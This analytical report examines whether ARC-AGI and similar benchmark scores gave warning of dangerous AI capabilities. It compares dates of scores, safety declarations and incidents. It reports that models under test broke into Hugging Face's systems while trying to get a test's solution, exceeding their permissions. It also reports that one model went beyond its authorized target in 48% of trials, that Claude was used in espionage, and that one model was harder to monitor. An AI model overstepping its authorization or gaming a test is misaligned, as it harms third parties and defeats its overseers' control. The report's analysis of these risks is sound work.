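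Staff opinions have similar problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the framing was poor and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR still agreed that the risk from the models of that time was very low.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which METR measured participants' results instead of relying on opinions. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training script, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

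Both groups had AI help, so the experiment measures the improvement from one model to the next. The speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. The pilot also used a single task with an obvious number to improve. That task resembles the work on which agents have done best, so a gain of this size is unsurprising, and the pilot can't show whether Fable 5 would help as much with choosing what to work on.

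### Is faster well-specified work enough?

Doubling a company's overall progress requires far more than doubling the speed of its researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, the effective scale of training grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

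Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't automatically get more of it. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research output = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling output with the same computing power requires nine times as much labor. Allowing for some uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. That agreement is encouraging but supports the model only weakly, given METR's criticism of the earlier survey.

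The result is sensitive to the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally. Tripling the output would take about five times as much labor if labor mattered twice as much as computing power, and 27 times as much if it mattered half as much.

These estimates are relevant to the claim that research taste is a bottleneck. If researchers must still make certain decisions at their old speed, and those decisions used to take a share *s* of their time, then AI can make the researchers at most 1/*s* times as productive. A tenfold gain requires *s* to be at most a tenth. So if Cotra is roughly right, either the decisions that need human taste took little of researchers' time, or AI already helps with them.

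Such a bottleneck limits the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If choosing directions took 5% of the time, research could speed up by at most a factor of twenty. But this calculation leaves out the quality of the decisions. Agents can test a good researcher's ideas faster than the company's people can come up with more good ones, and the extra experiments then test worse ideas.

Anthropic's apparent doubling happened while models were still poor at the judgment tasks, which people could do instead. This is good evidence that speeding up well-specified work is enough for a large acceleration. In its May review, METR made the related criticism that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal, and so add to the danger, before AI automated all of it.

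A dangerous feedback loop requires more than a one-time acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages: better models provide more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop speeds up only if each improvement leads to a larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement of 10 points leads to one of 8, then 6.4, and so on. The gains would shrink toward zero and add up to 50 points. If the first 10 led to 12 and the pattern continued, each gain would be larger than the last until some other input ran short.

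Davidson became much more confident that better models lead to more labor, because a moderate improvement in models had greatly increased useful work. The link from labor to total effort is more doubtful. A doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that computing power for experiments limits progress, but it could still become the limit a little later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which extra labor doesn't provide. Davidson therefore updated strongly towards full automation coming soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after it.

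Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for judging the loop, but it is among the hardest to check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The loop could cause harm even if it doesn't keep speeding up AI progress. If progress merely doubled in speed, governments and safety researchers would have half as long to prepare for each new ability. Whether this alone could lead to a catastrophe depends on what the new models can do and how quickly people respond, and no test of research ability measures either.

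There is less evidence about learning on the job. A new employee spends months finding out which data are unreliable, which experiments failed before and whose advice to trust. METR's longest tasks take a person days, and they have to be understandable to someone who has just arrived. Models' lack of this local knowledge could explain the short horizons inside OpenAI and Google, but so could vague or impossible requests. Companies can also write down much of what a newcomer has to learn and give it to every copy of a model at once.

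The evidence so far supports a limited version of the bottleneck argument. Weak taste probably holds back research in which each experiment is expensive and success takes years to recognize. It has not prevented the faster improvement that METR measured, but that measurement is based on well-specified tasks, so AECI could have risen twice as fast even if the models' progress on open-ended work had not accelerated at all.

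### Which research skills the benchmarks test

ARC-AGI-3 tests some things that researchers often do. Both a player in an unfamiliar game and someone tracking down an error in a training run have to form hypotheses, test them with little effort and drop the ones that fail. But people have already solved every game, while a researcher doesn't know whether a question has an answer or whether the answer will be worth the trouble.

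The results of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, suggest that skill at unfamiliar games and good research judgment are separate. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance on TASTE and well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's work. The TASTE score is noisy and the two models are not identical, but if the first skill brought the second, we would still expect some sign of it in these results.

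Humanity's Last Exam tests background knowledge that researchers need, but its questions have already been answered by someone, so it excludes most of the uncertainty in research. It also doesn't test the ability to finish a long project or to notice halfway through that the plan was wrong. ARC-AGI-3 tests those abilities only on the scale of a short game.

Learning on the job is the research skill closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because both involve acquiring new skills from limited experience. ARC-AGI-3 measures this on a small scale, since people learn each game in minutes and don't have to retain anything until the following week. A model could therefore reach the maximum score and still learn slowly over a month in a real laboratory. ARC-AGI-4, with its planned tasks that require new ideas, may come closer to testing the skills used in research. But a puzzle with a known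 solution can't test whether a model can tell which of two open questions is worth a month of a company's computing power.

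## When benchmarks fell and when dangerous capabilities appeared

If high puzzle or exam scores were a reliable warning, they should have come before the first serious incidents and before developers found their models dangerous. Comparing the dates is a way to check this without relying on anyone's choice of test conditions, but there are only a few events to compare.

The table lists the best published scores alongside the main safeguards, ratings and incidents. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the stronger set of protections that Anthropic's policy required for models that might help people make biological and similar weapons.

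| Date | Best scores | Safeguards, ratings and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1: 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | – |
| January 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam: 8% | – |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2: 8.6% | Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | ARC-AGI-2: about 16% | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology |
| November–December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2: 37.6%, or 54% with extra software | Anthropic discloses an espionage campaign run largely by AI |
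| March–April 2026 | ARC-AGI-3: 0.51% | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2: 92.5%; ARC-AGI-3: 7.8%, then 30.2% | OpenAI models compromise part of Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3: 100%; Humanity's Last Exam: 74.2% with tools | Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met |

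### How the scores rose

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of o3, an early reasoning model from the same company, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. In ARC Prize's results since June 2026, ten entries have the same score of 98.5%, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems.

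Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-2. Within nine months of its launch in March 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025), and the best system that used extra software to refine a model's answers scored 54%. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen days later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and less than six weeks after that, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

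Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead with that harness, scoring 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Someone who counts only those results could still call ARC-AGI-3 unsolved, even though GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network in every run.

The scores may have jumped so suddenly because a modest improvement in understanding could earn most of the points at once. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that half understands most of the games may therefore still score close to zero. If so, a forecaster watching the score would get very little warning before it jumped.

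Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more gradually. The best score was 8% in January 2025 and 65.0% in OpenAI's comparison of September 2026. Models used tools for the later score but not the earlier one, so the increase overstates how much their own knowledge grew.

The Foundation's annual contest provides evidence about the opposite possibility, that puzzle skill is enough to make a system dangerous. Entries must run offline. On December 4, 2026, the Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 part with a score of 91.25% on hidden puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same result. The previous year's winner scored 24%.

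Faisal describes a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. The best commercial model had scored 37.6% a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles. The smallest language model in Ren and colleagues' study of hazardous knowledge was more than six times as large as Faisal's. A model as small as Faisal's is very unlikely to be able to talk a novice through laboratory work or take over a company network, so that level of puzzle skill is almost certainly not enough for any of the four threats.

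### Precautions and demonstrated abilities

A developer may declare that a model has met a threshold because tests showed a dangerous ability, or because the developer can no longer rule one out. In the second case, we can't infer from the declaration when the ability arrived, or whether the model had it at all.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Opus 4 scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 11% on Humanity's Last Exam. These low scores don't prove that a model can be dangerous without puzzle skill or wide expert knowledge, because nobody had shown that Opus 4 was dangerous in the relevant way. The Active Site trial found that leading models from that summer gave novices no clear benefit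 in the laboratory.

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer, within two months of Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its safeguards for High-capability models anyway. The two companies took much the same precaution even though ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, almost four times as high as Opus 4 without them.

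Claude Mythos Preview provides much better evidence of a demonstrated ability. Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a government institute saw it take over a simulated company network that same month. Zeng and colleagues' chart of results up to July includes no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two leading public models of that spring, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on that test.

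OpenAI first gave Astra a Critical rating for cyber abilities as a precaution, because it could not rule out abilities at that level. At the launch in September, OpenAI stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. Expert assessments had found that, without its usual safeguards, the model could use previously unknown flaws to take control of well-protected browsers, and could gain extra privileges on well-protected operating systems. Yet Astra had the lowest of the four Humanity's Last Exam scores that OpenAI published for comparison.

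Anthropic's declaration on AI research in November describes a future danger, not one from Claude Fable 5.2, which it had released the day before. That model scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so the high benchmark scores came before the declared danger. The order is less clear if METR's estimate is right that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, because a large acceleration may have begun before the scores were high.

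Treating every declaration as the arrival of a capability would therefore put some dates too early and make the benchmarks' warnings look later than they were. Other dates are probably too late, because companies usually announce a rating around the time they release a model, and the model has the ability by the end of its training.

### Two incidents

Incidents are better evidence than declarations, because the damage doesn't depend on a company's judgment about a threshold.

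In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

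No commercial model was close to solving ARC-AGI-2 when this campaign took place, and by December the best one had reached only 37.6%. The case shows that a model weak at such puzzles can do most of the work in a real espionage campaign. But people chose the targets and made the key decisions, and they could have handled whatever surprised the model, so the case doesn't show what the model could have done alone. Outsiders also have to rely largely on Anthropic's account, and some security researchers complained that it contained few details they could check.

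People played a smaller part in the second incident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI said the models were trying to obtain the solution to ExploitGym, the test they had been set, and called the incident unprecedented.

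GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%, took part in the intrusion, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it primarily to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". OpenAI has published no score for that model on either benchmark, so the incident doesn't show that a system that does badly in unfamiliar games can break into a real company. A high ARC-AGI-3 score is plausible for the internal model, since Astra, which OpenAI released within two months, got nearly everything right with the better harness.

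The incident shows a weakness in relying on any public benchmark. A company's most capable system may have no public score when it does damage, so outsiders who rely on public scores will compare the incident with a different model's score.

Skill was also only part of the cause of the intrusion, which OpenAI came to attribute to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It later built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that, without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra is far better than Sol at both games and attacks, so in this test the more capable model was less likely to cause such an incident. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model might behave differently if it recognized the test, but nobody could have predicted from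 puzzle scores which of the two models was more likely to exceed its instructions.

The two incidents show that models can contribute to serious intrusions. Neither was a catastrophe, and intrusions like these are less severe than the harms OpenAI uses to define its thresholds.

### What the order of events refutes

Anyone who decided in March 2026 not to worry about AI-driven cyberattacks until a model scored 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have waited too long. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in April and OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face in July, but no official score passed 50% until September. The delay would have been too long whether the scores were low because of the harness, the scoring formula or a real weakness in the models.

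The same rule applied to ARC-AGI-2 would have failed in 2025. The espionage campaign was under way by mid-September, but by December the only system that had passed 50% on the benchmark used extra software.

On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the o3 preview scored over 75% in December 2024, five months before Anthropic's first ASL-3 protections and about nine months before the company detected the campaign. That score would have been a useful warning to anyone who treated it as one, but it is hard to know in advance which benchmark to watch. People who find an unsolved benchmark reassuring can also switch to a new one when the old one is solved. After the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, these people could cite a best score of 0.5%, although the models' capabilities had not changed.

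For Humanity's Last Exam, the result depends on the threshold score. ChatGPT agent passed 40% in July 2025, before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. A 70% threshold would have come too late for both incidents and for Astra's rating. A safety rule needs a threshold chosen in advance, and the published threat models don't explain why 40% on a broad exam should matter more than 70%.

So a low score on the newest benchmark did not show that a system was safe. To also show that the skill itself is unnecessary, we would need an example of a system that had the dangerous ability but lacked the skill, just as Ana delivered her parcels without being able to read a map.

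None of the events in the table is a clear counterexample. In the espionage campaign, people may have supplied the missing skill. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion has no known score, and neither does Mythos Preview. Sol is the best candidate because it has both attack results from controlled tests and an official puzzle score, 7.8%. Whether it is a counterexample depends on why it got that score.

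### Why models failed the games

In ARC-AGI-3, testers can replay every move beside the model's written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, covers 160 such replays from two models that preceded Sol. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, then checked the findings by hand.

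Most often, a model identified what an action did but could not work out how the game worked. In one game, the player must copy a target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

The models also misidentified new games as old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves on actions that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about combinations of keys as Breakout.

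A model could also win a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions with play based on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The error didn't matter until the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 kept using the same theory there and never recovered.

Taken at face value, these are failures of the skill that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. ARC Prize thinks agents will fail similarly at real work when they meet unfamiliar websites and internal tools that nobody has described to them. An intruder in an unfamiliar network would presumably get stuck too if they saw that a command had some effect but misunderstood why.

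The official harness was another cause, because it discarded a model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reports that no leading model had completed more than the first level of one public game with that harness. With OpenAI's two changed settings, Sol completed all six levels. The model and the game were the same, so the official result on that game did not show that Sol lacked the skill.

This explanation fits some of the failures in the May review better than others. GPT-5.5 tended to name the right idea and then drop it. In one game it identified the mirror effect that mattered, but kept returning to the idea that it might be playing Tetris or Pong. We might expect this from a player that forgets its train of thought after every move.

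Opus 4.7 had almost the opposite problem. It committed early to a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it for the rest of the game. Forgetting explains this less well, because the model kept its mistaken theory. The harness may still have contributed if brief notes preserved a conclusion without the reasons to doubt it. But Opus 4.7's failures look more like a real weakness in learning from evidence than GPT-5.5's do.

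The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also less direct. The model did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so the Foundation analyzed separate runs in which the model was asked for fuller explanations. Any model's written explanation may also differ from what determined its move.

The scoring formula adds to the problem by turning partial skill into a score very close to zero. In a game of seven levels, the first level carries 1/28 of the weight (1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28). A model that won only the first level of every such game, at human speed, would score about 3.6%. Opus 4.7 understood the first level of one game correctly by its fourth step and won it, but scored 0.15% for that game. Sol scored 7.8%, well above these figures, and was the first leading model to win a whole game in a verified run, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

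Sol also did well at some commercial games. OpenAI cites a randomized challenge that Sol completed in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the game is a sequel and the training data could have included a great deal about the original.

Replays show that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned next. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's much more precise. Better notes may therefore explain some of the improvement over earlier models on the standard harness. An attacker whose software already saves a model's work would gain less from that improvement than the rise in the score suggests.

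Sol is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that serious cyberattacks require some skill at unfamiliar problems. With its reasoning preserved, Sol came fairly close to the average human tester on the public games, and its attack results are what we would expect if that much skill is enough. Those results do refute the stronger claim that such attacks require a model to outperform people at unfamiliar games, as Astra does.

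Opus 4.6 is a better candidate, since it got halfway through the simulated network attack on average despite scoring under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If it shared the weakness of its successor, Opus 4.7, a model that was really poor at working out new rules could still get far into a weakly defended network. But Opus 4.6 did not complete the attack, and it succeeded at one game variant with a specialized harness, which suggests that it did not lack the skill entirely.

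Attackers may also be using low-scoring models now. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 3.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 and its October version at 5.81%, when the leading models scored above 95%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that attackers are using cheap open models but has not said which ones. If those models score about as low as DeepSeek's, models that fail nearly all of the benchmark's games are already useful to criminals, who can supply the judgment themselves.

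## What forecasters and researchers took the benchmarks to show

Before most of these events, biology specialists had said which test results would make them expect more danger. Others found the same models' puzzle scores reassuring.

### The 2025 survey on biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

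The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The Institute then described thirteen abilities that AI models might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. If models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5%. A few other abilities raised the median by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

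Most respondents did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered. The experts tied the risk to a practical test in the relevant field, but most of them were off by at least five years on when a model would pass it, so a government that planned around their dates would have prepared much too late.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% isn't an estimate of how much harm that one ability would do. If models beat top virologists by early 2026, AI has advanced faster than the respondents expected, and they may have been thinking of everything else such models could do. Their answers therefore make sense whether the skill itself helps attackers or merely improves as the danger grows.

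Estimates also did not jump after a model passed. Some months after o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a second survey, asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%. The two panels differed, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but the second panel evidently did not find o3's result as alarming as the first panel had said such a result would be.

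The second panel also predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, although 17 people are too few to show that virologists in general predict worse. Forecasters made opposite errors in the two surveys. Models passed the written test much earlier than forecasters expected, then helped novices in the laboratory less than expected. People would make both errors if they believed the test and the laboratory required much the same skill.

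After 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those increases are slow, and the first panel's record of predicting dates is a reason not to rely on these forecasts.

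The 0.3% median is uncertain because respondents disagreed widely. In the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but people can also converge by deferring to each other. Events will not settle the question soon, because even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in 2028, compared with 99.7% if the risk were 0.3%.

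Surveys like these are good evidence of what informed people regard as a warning sign, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. They can also show what else those people think affects the risk. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if two precautions that benchmark scores don't reflect were also in place: AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

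### The argument for reassurance

In April 2025, the same month o3's virology result appeared, o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Some people took this as clear evidence that AI was far from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that forecasts of AGI within five years would prove wrong.

In its strongest form, their argument treats a low ARC-AGI score as much more informative than a high one. A high score proves little, because a developer can train a model on similar puzzles. But ordinary people average 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so a system that scores 3% lacks something that most adults have. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge compared this to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification, in which a test can refute a claim but never prove it. The argument is harder to attack than it looks, because its supporters needn't believe that intelligence consists of solving puzzles, only that a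 generally intelligent system could solve these.

They also need a premise about speed, since a system that fails today might pass next year. The online essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* points out that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly a flat line. It adds that the length of task models can complete has not been reliably doubling for the kinds of task they struggle with. If models had improved only somewhat in two years, the natural guess was that they would improve only somewhat in the next two.

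Strange failures at easy tasks seemed to confirm this. In one game of hangman, OpenAI's o4-mini said that its word had no B, then revealed that the word was "butterfly". When someone else tried the game, the model played it properly. Such lapses are evidence against the claim that a system matches a person, but they are less reassuring about its dangers if an attacker can try again.

The premise about speed turned out to be wrong, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 fifteen months after o3 scored 3%. The flat line was weak evidence from the start, because steady progress can produce one. Ho and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to relate a model's capability to its score. If capability starts six units below a benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, this curve gives yearly scores of 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The first three scores show almost no progress,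 although capability grew as much in those years as in any others. A new benchmark designed to be too hard for current models will nearly always start on the flat part of the curve.

### From "not general" to "not dangerous"

Even if the premise about speed had been right, the argument would still be about AGI. Anyone who takes it as reassurance about a catastrophe makes the unstated assumption that a system has to be generally intelligent before it can be dangerous.

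ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, one missing skill is enough to show that a system isn't AGI, but the system may still have the skills that a particular danger requires. A more demanding definition of AGI makes it easier to show that a system falls short, but also makes that result less reassuring.

In July 2026, when Sol had just scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, The Algorithmic Bridge used a very demanding definition of AGI: "there is no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated". By this standard, the Foundation could delay when a model counts as AGI by releasing a new version. The essay may well have been right that Sol was not AGI, but Sol still took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face that month.

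o3's results also cast doubt on the unstated assumption that a system needs the skills ARC-AGI tests to add to catastrophic risk. Its performance on the virology test met the condition under which the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic five times higher, yet it scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Either those experts were wrong about what the virology test meant, which the laboratory trial makes plausible, or a system can increase the risk while failing nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

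An AI system would presumably need most human abilities to outmaneuver governments and companies for years without human help. Someone who fears only that kind of catastrophe can more reasonably treat "not AGI" as good news.

### Reactions to GPT-6 Astra

The argument could no longer rely on the puzzle scores after OpenAI and ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) had told a workshop that large-scale pretraining was no longer improving true generalization. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that after Astra he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward. The summary gives neither his old date nor his new one, so it's unclear how far he moved it. His remark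 about pretraining may still be right, because OpenAI also changed how it used reinforcement learning.

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't raising its standard in response to Astra. Its reason was that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. A test of recursive self-improvement would measure one of the four threats far more directly than any puzzle does.

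TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Mike Knoop, another co-founder, also wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. So some of the public reaction was to an unfair comparison.

Others were much less cautious. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. Their statements provide very little evidence about Astra.

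The reaction of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is more informative because the results went partly against the skepticism he is known for. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI is "not proof" of AGI. He thought the key question was how robustly Astra can model new situations, and he expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He still worried about new risks and doubted that the world was ready. He also noted that Astra seemed harder to monitor than earlier systems, which is a bad combination with its greater ability.

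Marcus stressed that his view was very tentative, but he clearly rejected the hidden step. He did not think Astra was AGI, and he did not find that reassuring. His praise is not entirely disinterested either, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs the kind of symbolic models Astra builds.

### Mathematics and Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more than any of these people, and mathematics was a major reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

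Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do so.

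Patel thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models better, and they can often find out through persistent trial and error. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central technique.

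One objection to the transformer example is that the right combination of known ideas is easy to identify in hindsight, but researchers at the time had a great many combinations to try. Persistence also goes further in mathematics, because checking a proof takes far fewer resources than a large training run. Patel also cites OpenAI's figures on its heaviest AI users among researchers, whose daily spending on coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in the summer of 2026. The figures show how much these researchers rely on AI, but they don't measure research progress.

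In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models still lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all office work are wrong. Patel agrees with much of the skeptics' description of current models, and his new forecast does not assume that models have become good learners. He disagrees with the skeptics about whether AI research has to wait for better learning.

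### Forecasters who expect a slower pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years. The researchers also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a machine can check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

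Slow adoption by organizations delays the benefits of AI more than it delays attacks. A hospital can't use a new tool without approval, training and tested procedures, which a criminal doesn't need. The hospital may also be slow to install the fix that would keep the criminal out. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense. They don't offer slow adoption as protection against misuse.

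Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a different reason for expecting a longer wait. Erdil doubts that better AI systems could keep speeding up research for long with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%. Both think that even a 20% chance would call for a serious plan, which civilization does not have.

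Neither Erdil nor Kokotajlo treats games as the decisive test. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, in 2027, thirteen years before the median date for full automation. Kokotajlo thinks that current systems' inefficient use of data will largely disappear once AI has automated AI research. If he is right, efficient learning would result from the most dangerous step, the automation of AI research, and would come too late to serve as a warning of it.
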